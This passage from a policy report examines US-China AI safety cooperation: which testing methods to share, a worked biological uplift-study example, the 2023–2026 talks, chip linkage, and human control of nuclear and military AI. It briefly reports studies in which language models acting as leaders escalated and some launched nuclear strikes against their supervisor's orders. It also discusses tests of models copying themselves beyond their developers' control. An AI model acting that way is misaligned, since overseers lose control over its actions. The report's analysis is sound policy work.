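Sheehan proposes "safety in parallel", in which neither country makes its safety work depend on what the other does. He does not want American officials to offer chips in return for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks measures adopted half-heartedly as a concession to a foreign government would achieve little. If Chinese officials want only a bargain, he would walk away.

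The exchanges also would not require trust. American officials should not take a Chinese colleague's word that China takes a risk seriously. But if they discuss the risk in detail, they can often tell whether the colleague has thought about it and whether anyone is building safeguards. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions. If technical details are too risky to share, he would discuss general approaches to testing instead.

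RAND suggests starting with those less technical subjects, including systems for managing risk, "red lines" that mark when a model's behaviour becomes too dangerous, incident reporting, and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it. RAND also wants contact to begin early. American and Soviet experts already knew each other when sharing nuclear locks came up, while the lack of such contact made it harder to share them with China and Pakistan.

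RAND is cautious about sharing technical work, though it acknowledges that Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of the same techniques eventually. It argues that even a few months' delay could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a fair argument for withholding a technique that makes AI much more capable, but a poor one for withholding a technique that mainly prevents accidents, since people around the world would spend those months using Chinese models without it. Sheehan adds that the next breakthrough in testing or safety could just as easily come from China, in which case Americans would want the Chinese to share it.

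Others want more technical exchange than RAND does. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt Sheehan's parallel approach for the official dialogue. They want government experts to compare testing protocols, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and ways of keeping models under control, starting with cyber attacks, weapons and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Daniel Castro's China Daily article, the subject of ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), proposes joint research and red-team testing, as well as incident reporting. He argues that the two countries can do this without having the same laws, and compares it to American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety. The comparison is limited because a lock does not make a nuclear weapon more powerful, while a good method for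 testing whether AI can attack a network may also help someone train AI to do it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information. Its first example of what rivals could share is risk thresholds, the test results at which a developer has to act. It also includes some evaluations, though it cites Bucknall and colleagues, who consider evaluations harder to share than protocols.

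### Where American and Chinese documents agree

A topic that is safe to share is of little use if only one country cares about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 official and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find concerns that both countries share. It left out international declarations to focus on what each country told its own people.

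Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 relevant passages. They labelled each passage with the risks and the methods of governing AI it mentioned, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of the authors then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each category, and discussed any grades that differed. They graded overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if the two countries mostly saw the matter differently.

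| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
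| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Dangerous capabilities include helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement that AI could do this, but the two countries approached the danger differently. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much more an attacker could do with AI than with the internet alone. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals, but as one of more than 20 kinds of forbidden content, along with gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing certain questions and still give a patient attacker a lot of help by answering seemingly innocent ones.

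The comparison is partly out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially Biden's order, which Trump cancelled in January 2025. The American half therefore describes a policy that no longer exists. In early 2024, a Chinese standard dropped its mention of chemical and biological weapons between drafts, but China's official guidance has since covered AI-aided weapons in more detail. The two countries may now agree more about this danger than the grades suggest.

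The method was also fairly subjective. The researchers did not calculate how often different readers gave the same passage the same label. Broad words like "transparency" can make agreement look stronger than it is, since some of the Chinese rules in that category were about how apps recommend posts. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. They recommend that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and leave the reliability of ordinary commercial products to standards bodies.

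### What the two countries could share about a biological test

In the better version of the opening example, the two countries share a method for testing biological risk but keep their own test questions secret. The method might be an uplift study, which measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. Casper and Mindermann list such studies, and practical thresholds to go with them, among the priorities for biological safety.

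Suppose each country recruits 120 people with some training in biology. Half, chosen at random, can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model with its safeguards switched off. All of them plan harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills to making a pathogen. In one country, 12 of the 60 people without the model succeed (20%), as do 27 of the 60 with it (45%), so the uplift is 25 percentage points. The two countries have agreed to hold back any model with an uplift above 15 points.

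With groups this small, chance alone could move the result about 16 points either way, so the true uplift could be anything from 9 to 41 points. One government might hold the model back because the best estimate is above the 15-point threshold, while the other might release it because the true figure could be below 15. Before they test anything, they need to agree on how to apply the threshold to an uncertain result. The most cautious rule would be to release a model only if the whole range is below the threshold. With groups of 60, that would hold back almost half of all models that give no help at all. Four times as many volunteers would halve the margin of error and let nearly all of those models through.

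The two governments could publish all of this. Other parts of the project need more care:

| Part of the test | How to share it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, number of volunteers, statistical rule | Publish | Both countries need the same method, and it does not explain how to make anything dangerous |
| Threshold, and what happens above it | Publish | Outsiders can then see what a developer should have done |
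| Who may test, and what access they need | Publish | A test means little if the developer can choose a friendly tester |
| Stages of an attack that the test covers | General terms | A detailed list could serve as a plan |
| How hard testers tried to get dangerous help | General terms | The partner needs to know that the test was serious, but not which tricks worked |
| Results for released models | General terms, such as above or below the threshold | Exact scores on each task would show attackers which model to use for what |
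| Tasks, correct answers and marking guides | Secret | Attackers could learn from them, and developers could train models to pass |
| Prompts and extra training that drew out the most help | Secret | They would make other models more dangerous |
| The model's dangerous answers, and results for unreleased models | Secret | They contain harmful knowledge or show how advanced a developer is |

The methods for drawing out a model's abilities are the hardest to share safely. Testers want to know the worst a model could do, so they look for instructions or extra training that improve its performance. In a harmless example from Bucknall and colleagues, models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A similar instruction that made models better at tasks involving pathogens would help anyone who wanted a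 biological weapon. Testers could still tell their partners that they had removed the safeguards, whether they had retrained the model, and how many hours they had spent on it.

Filters for training data are another difficult case. Casper and Mindermann want developers to share filters that keep weapons-related material out of the data. This could prevent a good deal of harm, but an attacker could use a detailed list of what to remove as a guide to what to read. Developers could publish the general categories of removed material and how well the filter works, and give the filter itself only to companies that agree to protect it.

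The two countries could check each other's competence by first applying the method to a harmless subject, such as brewing, using an old open-weight model that anyone can download. They could then share everything, including the tasks and answers. If they got very different results, they would know that they understood the method differently. This would not prove that either country was honest about its real tests. Bucknall and colleagues mention early systems that let outsiders run a test without seeing its contents, but these need further work.

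The rule also has to work for open-weight models. Casper and Mindermann want testers to try retraining such a model for harm, as an attacker might, before the developer publishes it. Beijing might see a stricter rule for open-weight models as an attack on Chinese companies, most of which publish their best models. For this reason, MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to press China to give up open models. A rule that applied one threshold to whatever an attacker could obtain would be easier to defend. For an open-weight model, testers would measure the uplift after retraining, and an American developer that published its model would face the same test.

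Guest and Williams would rather share tests for evasive abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, than tests for biological weapons abilities. They argue that a rival has little to gain from AI that escapes its own operators but could use a biological weapon against others. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. A model needs many of the same skills to break out of a test environment as to break into a company's network, and China's draft export controls treat such an escape as a cyber ability. Guest and Williams also admit that tests of whether a model can act on its own may help developers build better agents. Still, a government that could share only one of the two kinds of test in detail should choose tests for evasive abilities.

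### Questions for a research funder

A foundation or agency that is considering a project with researchers from the other country could ask these questions, once its lawyers have confirmed that the project is legal:

- Which major risk would the project reduce, and who in each country would use the results?
- Would developers want the results even if they did not care about safety? If so, the project probably has a large capability externality.
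- Would the rival gain more than the home country, and how long would it need to make the same discovery alone?
- Does the work require secrets about weapons, computer networks or unreleased models?
- What could a partner infer from the choice of subject, or from a sudden interest in it?
- Could a dishonest partner plant a backdoor, misuse the equipment or use the results for censorship, and would anyone notice?
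- Could the researchers achieve most of the benefit with a less detailed exchange?
- If AI became safer, would developers keep their existing precautions or use the improvement to go faster?
- How much harm could result if the researchers did not share their work at all?

A common definition of an AI incident would do well on nearly all of these questions. It would let each country understand the other's reports without sharing secrets or making any model more capable. A joint test of whether AI can break into a power company would do badly on several, but it could reveal a danger that nobody had noticed. The definition would not prevent any attacks on its own.

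The main objection to choosing topics by how safe they are to share is that the safest topics may matter least, so a funder who simply picked the lowest risk ratings could pay for years of meetings without making AI any safer. Protocols get the lowest ratings because they consist of what everyone already knows. Siddiqui and colleagues found the strongest agreement on transparency and reliability, which have little to do with stopping a pandemic. Guest and Williams concede that talks might be more productive if participants could discuss private information about unreleased models. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ratings cannot show which projects are worth the risk.

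The objection is weaker for dangers that people already know how to reduce. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, but lacked strong enough incentives to use them. In such cases, a routine protocol that every major developer followed could do more good than a new technique. Some important measures also require little sharing. To guard against biological attacks, Casper and Mindermann recommend that DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, and a country can explain its screening rules without revealing anything about its AI.

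It is hardest to decide which safety research to share when the risk is loss of control. Sheehan notes that even the world's best AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful, so writing down current knowledge will not be enough. He accepts that safety in parallel might not be enough either. A reliable method for controlling very powerful AI would also make that AI far more useful, and the government whose scientists found the method first would have strong reasons both to share it and to keep it secret.

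## Talks between the two governments, 2023 to 2026

Officials need repeated meetings to agree on a test method or a definition of an AI incident, and the American and Chinese governments have found it hard to keep meeting. They announced talks on AI after a summit in California in 2023 and again after summits in Beijing and Washington in 2026. By early December 2026, they had publicly confirmed only two sessions between officials, one in Geneva and one during trade negotiations.

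### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Biden wanted to restore contact between the two militaries, much of which Beijing had cut off in August 2022, and to get Chinese help against the fentanyl trade. Xi wanted relief from American technology restrictions and told Biden they were hurting China's legitimate interests. Washington had tightened its chip controls a month earlier. Both governments announced they would hold talks on AI but did not name the topics, the agencies or a date.

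The talks took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024 the delegations met in Geneva for one day. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, led the Americans together with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technologies. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

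Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that the United States wanted to exchange views on the risks of AI, planned no joint research and would not negotiate over its technology controls. The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss those controls and a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. Afterwards, each government published its own account and called the discussion constructive. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

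### Why Geneva led to nothing regular

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the make-up of the delegations. They want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts, so that each delegation can discuss the subject and commit its government to a next step. The leaders of the Geneva delegations had very different jobs. China's was a diplomat who handles relations with North America, so he could explain what Beijing thinks of sanctions but was poorly placed to compare ways of testing a model. However, the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science ministry and the internet regulator, so the choice of leader may have been a bigger problem than the choice of members.

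The two official accounts are better evidence that the two sides had different agendas. Each government spent part of the day complaining about the other's conduct. The Americans had already ruled out negotiating over chips, so the Chinese complaint could not win a concession on them, and Beijing had little reason to discuss its own misuse of AI with a government that was restricting its industry. Chinese officials may have considered chips part of the subject, since TC260's framework later listed a foreign cut-off of chips among the risks to AI *anquan*.

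In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing, and the Chinese government announced that a second round of AI talks would take place at a suitable time. The American election came ten weeks later, and the second round never happened. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima that November that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so agreement on AI was still possible despite the failure of these talks.

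Both governments had reasons to make themselves look good in their accounts of the Geneva talks, and neither has published minutes. Their accounts clearly show that their agendas did not match, but it is harder to know whether better-matched delegations would have overcome that.

### The lapse of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration held no AI dialogue with Beijing that year. The two countries fought a trade war instead. In May 2025 they set up a regular trade consultation, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a leading American negotiator.

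Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to halt shipments of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, effectively end its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and stop retaliating against American chip companies. The deal did not cover AI safety, although Xi named AI as one of several fields where he saw good prospects for cooperation.

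The two governments bargained over chips and minerals for most of a year before they returned to AI risk. By then they also had a group of officials who met every few months and could add a topic to an existing agenda. The Geneva talks had no such group.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Wall Street Journal had reported a week earlier that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side.

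The weeks before the visit were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes American sanctions on three Chinese companies over satellite images that had helped Iran strike US forces. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had also accused Chinese organisations in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Any American official who wanted to discuss AI safety with China therefore had to do so soon after the US government had accused Chinese organisations of stealing the technology.

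Some Chinese advisers thought the tension was a reason to talk. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security research centre at Tsinghua University, warned on 12 May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. She also argued that talk of an AI race increased mistrust and weakened the incentives for safety.

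The presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed the agreement on 19 May but gave no topics or date. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn, which gave officials a deadline.

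MacCarthy and Schonander published their advice in July, when the dialogue was still a plan. They recommended a modest exchange of technical practices, without the negotiation that arms control talks involve. An exchange would require less of each government than a treaty, and the two sides could learn something from the first meeting even if they agreed on nothing.

### Washington, September 2026

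Before Xi's visit, the two governments had different complaints about AI. Asia Times (2026) predicted that they would focus on managing the risks of the most advanced models and protecting intellectual property. The United States was concerned about intellectual property because of distillation. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared falling behind, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

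Officials met the weekend before the summit, at the eighth round of the trade consultation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges candid and constructive, as both sides had described Geneva. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for serious AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry had led the Chinese delegation in 2024.

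Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that Xi wanted looser controls on advanced chips and an end to American arms sales to Taiwan. He told Trump that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Both presidents could support a dialogue on these terms, because Trump wanted no new limits and Xi's principle did not specify any.

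The two governments published separate texts. The table compares the AI passage in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with the one from China's State Council. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
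| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

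Apart from the names, the texts are so similar that officials probably agreed on the wording. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, which Trump adopted because he dislikes the word "artificial". Elsewhere, the term usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, which does not exist yet. An American reader unaware of the administration's usage could think the dialogue covered only this future technology, while the Chinese text plainly covers AI in use today.

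The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. The Chinese passage on the dialogue still uses "AI" throughout, and "applicable" does not specify which technologies the American term covers. The different terms should do little harm if the people running the dialogue know they mean the same systems. They could matter more for the incident channel, where each side needs to know in advance which events to report.

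ChinaTechNews reports that during the visit Xi proposed further talks and joint efforts to stop people from misusing AI. In the texts' passages on the dialogue, the governments promise to exchange views but do not mention misuse. Neither government committed to test a model, hold one back or share its test results with the other.

ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who valued the summit's emphasis on regular work between officials and thought this could make the relationship more stable than personal diplomacy alone. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that on 28 September Guo said China was ready to keep communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue. He also repeated China's argument from Geneva that the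 United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, but this time Beijing presented that aim as compatible with talks with the United States.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the most detailed public plan for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He wanted to reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but warned that Americans should have "no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

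This is close to Sheehan's "safety in parallel", but it would work only if CAISI and China's internet regulator sent people who knew their tests. If the delegations only described their current procedures, the Chinese might spend much of the session on political questions and the Americans on cyber attacks. The exchange would be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand to focus on one danger, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

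Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit, the new rule was more urgent for Beijing than testing methods.

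Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that their departments had helped draft the latest restrictions. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Xi called for better coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, Global Times (2026) reports. At the summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

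It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, and he attended it, so the governments could count the summit as the exchange they had promised. There is no public sign of a separate session, a list of AI delegates or any exchange of testing methods. When the summit ended, the American government had not yet published its own account of the talks.

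Bessent described the best-known result in a CNBC television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with such an agreement but does not confirm it. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

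In the same interview, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. He may have had good evidence, but he is also in charge of the safety dialogue. A Chinese delegate who heard him could wonder whether Washington would use what it learned about Chinese testing to make the same argument again.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Infobae's *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami* (2026) gives the theme as growth through deregulation, abundant energy and innovation, which leaves little room for AI safety. But the agenda may not matter much for the two presidents. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that the United States had removed much of the substance from the agenda and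 treated the summit as a setting for their meeting. The most pressing subjects are chips and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced a session of the AI dialogue at the summit.

### Whether to trade safety for chips

At talks in Woodside, Geneva and Washington, Chinese leaders asked for relief from American technology controls. American officials disagree with some outside advisers about whether to offer this relief in return for safety measures, an approach diplomats call linkage.

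Sheehan rejects linkage because he expects little from half-hearted concessions. A regulator who adopts a test as a concession, rather than because it seems useful, may do the least that satisfies the Americans and has less reason to improve the test when models change. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep chips, open-model policy and access to American models out of the talks. The Geneva talks give their position some support, since the delegations spent time on a chip dispute they had no power to settle.

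Supporters of a bargain doubt that Beijing will accept costly limits without getting something in return. China might exchange incident reports because it wants the information. It would need a stronger reason to hold back a model that its companies could sell around the world, especially if American companies were ahead and Beijing suspected that the limit would keep them ahead. Looser chip controls are the concession Beijing most obviously wants, so removing them from the talks may leave it with no reason to agree.

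In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, compensating the follower can make a promise of safety worthwhile for both sides. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, a promise of full safety by both sides would raise the leader's expected result from 0.2 to 1, while the follower would get 0 with or without the promise. The leader could therefore give the follower anything worth less than 0.8 to keep the promise, and both would be better off.

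Giving the follower chips in return for its promise would also reduce the leader's advantage, which the calculation leaves out. If the lead fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and the follower then broke its promise, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 80% to 90%. The follower could withdraw a safety rule overnight, but the leader could not easily take back chips already running in the follower's data centres. The bargain would need some way to check compliance and would be safer if the leader delivered the chips in stages.

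The chips that Washington is willing to sell may also be worth too little to Beijing. Bessent said in November that the H200, an older Nvidia chip, was the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to build their own. If he is right, offering more H200s would not persuade Beijing to do much more on safety. Beijing would probably value the most advanced chips more, but these would do the most to help China catch up, so they are the hardest for an American president to offer.

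Some bargains do not involve chips. Each country could agree to hold back models above a shared risk threshold if the other does the same. The leading country could offer other discoveries in exchange, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager studied. Tariffs and investment could also be part of a deal, although a concession on farm exports could collapse in a dispute unrelated to AI.

The case against linkage is stronger for the current dialogue than it would be for binding limits on powerful models. The two governments are only discussing an exchange of information, which can benefit both without concessions, whereas a country that expected to lose from binding limits would want something in return. It would be sensible to exchange methods first, without conditions, and to bargain over limits only when each side could judge what the other was promising.

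Keeping AI risk and trade apart will be difficult because the AI dialogue began inside the trade consultation and Bessent works on both. This keeps officials in touch, but it also means that a dispute over one subject can disrupt talks on the other. During the Shenzhen week, China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures against the new chip rule. If the trade truce collapsed, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue along with the rest of the agenda, even if no one had formally linked them. Technical work would be more likely to continue if the two countries' testing bodies had a separate line of contact.

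### What the governments have carried out

The public record up to early December 2026 supports only a short list of completed commitments.

| Commitment | Announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | Both governments, November 2023 | Carried out once, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| A second round of those talks | China, August 2024 | Did not happen |
| A new government dialogue on AI | China, May 2026 | Begun with one session during the September trade talks |
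| Another exchange in November | Both governments, September 2026 | The presidents discussed AI; no public sign of a separate session |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | No public sign that it is working |
| An exchange of testing practices | Bessent, November 2026 | No public sign that it has begun |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, November 2026 | No published text or means of checking |

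The only commitments the two governments have clearly carried out are commitments to meet. There is no public evidence that the talks led either country to change a test, rule or safeguard. Private exchanges may have influenced officials, but there is no evidence of that so far either.

Trade talks show that even popular commitments can move slowly. The presidents agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade to discuss tariff cuts, and the White House said in September that it was in operation. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the board first met on 13 November, by video. The tariff cuts, on $30 billion of goods from each country, still had no starting date after the Shenzhen summit. Ten weeks without a working incident channel is therefore not strong evidence that the governments have abandoned it. However, the AI dialogue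 has no public schedule comparable to that of the Board of Trade, which has a confirmed first meeting and a working group on agriculture that plans to meet soon.

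## Nuclear weapons, military AI and warning channels for incidents

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported in matching sentences that the presidents had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents also agreed that their countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly.

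Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, counts the two presidents' statement on human control over nuclear weapons as a success because China so rarely endorses any statement on the subject. But in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* he says he would not call it an agreement. The presidents signed nothing, and neither government defined "human control" or offered a way to check it.

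### Why the two governments could agree

In 2021 an American national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, suggested that the government promise this publicly. He told ChinaTalk that people at the Defense Department found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI decide. The government included the promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, partly because officials were busy arguing about bigger issues. Britain and France made similar promises that year, and the United States spent about two more years seeking one from China.

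The Defense Department's reaction helps explain why Beijing could agree. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted. The Communist Party keeps tight control of China's nuclear weapons and is unlikely to want software to control them. Beijing could also accept the sentence without disclosing the size or readiness of its arsenal, which mattered because it had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

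A promise that doesn't require either country to give anything up is weak evidence that either would accept one that does. Such a promise could still be useful later if a general in either country proposed a faster, automated response and a colleague wanted a reason to refuse.

### What a human decision leaves to software

The 2022 American promise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself and leaves out warning systems that detect an attack and software that advises leaders how to respond.

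A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning. Software could combine radar and satellite signals, report a 90% chance that missiles were coming and recommend a counterattack. A human would still make the decision, but almost entirely on information from the software. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An officer who saw only a combined probability might have had less reason to doubt the warning.

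Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present-day AI could worsen people's blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information in a crisis. McGuire, however, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve the detection of attacks. He may be right, since a system that raises fewer false alarms makes a mistaken launch less likely. But officials would need to know how it behaves in a crisis unlike any in its training data, and there are very few real cases to test it on.

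The Pentagon already plans to bring nuclear command and control into a programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI sorting the incoming information. This is one of the programme's five priorities, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

Fujimoto and Benz also review experiments in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyber attacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five tended to escalate early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These simulations used general-purpose models, so they are weak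 evidence of how often a military system would give bad advice. But they give governments a reason to test advisory software for escalation before an officer relies on it.

### Whether the statement still holds

Neither government has publicly withdrawn the Lima statement. American law also supports it. In December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But Donald Trump's administration has not published any text with China that builds on the statement.

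On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration also covers subjects such as United Nations reform and fuel supplies, but not AI, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Putin said nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AI in warning systems would be a natural subject for that dialogue. China might find it easier to discuss than cuts to its arsenal, which it has always refused to negotiate with the United States and Russia.

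Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit goes beyond nuclear weapons, but he described the commitment in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, The Straits Times reports. He then referred to major military operations. A rule for all military decisions could forbid defensive guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship. A rule for major operations alone would allow those guns, but also many smaller drone attacks. Commanders could not follow the commitment until the governments chose one version.

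### Declarations on military AI

Countries have also tried to set common standards for military AI in general. The United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Neither the declaration nor the summit documents are binding.

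| Document | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | General support for responsible use and more discussion | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed principles, including human control over nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
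| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Principles for putting responsible use into practice | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The American declaration is the most useful to a military planner because it lists steps for armed forces to take. The REAIM documents come from a broader group of countries, which should make them easier for China to endorse, but China endorsed only the vaguest of them. China's 2021 position paper had already called for weapons to stay under human control, so it probably did not object to that principle. It may have disliked signing a standard written largely by American allies, or wanted the United Nations to take the lead.

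China may also have declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint because of its wording on nuclear weapons. The blueprint called for human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, much like the American promise of 2022. Two months later, China accepted the narrower Lima sentence. Beijing may have wanted to avoid a commitment on warning systems, though it might simply have preferred a statement by the two presidents to a conference document. American diplomats could find out by proposing a sentence on warning systems alone.

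The American refusal in A Coruña weakens the case that China is the only obstacle. Neither country has supported the newest document, so the Lima sentence and the 2023 call to action are the only texts in this group that both have supported.

### Why earlier hotlines went unanswered

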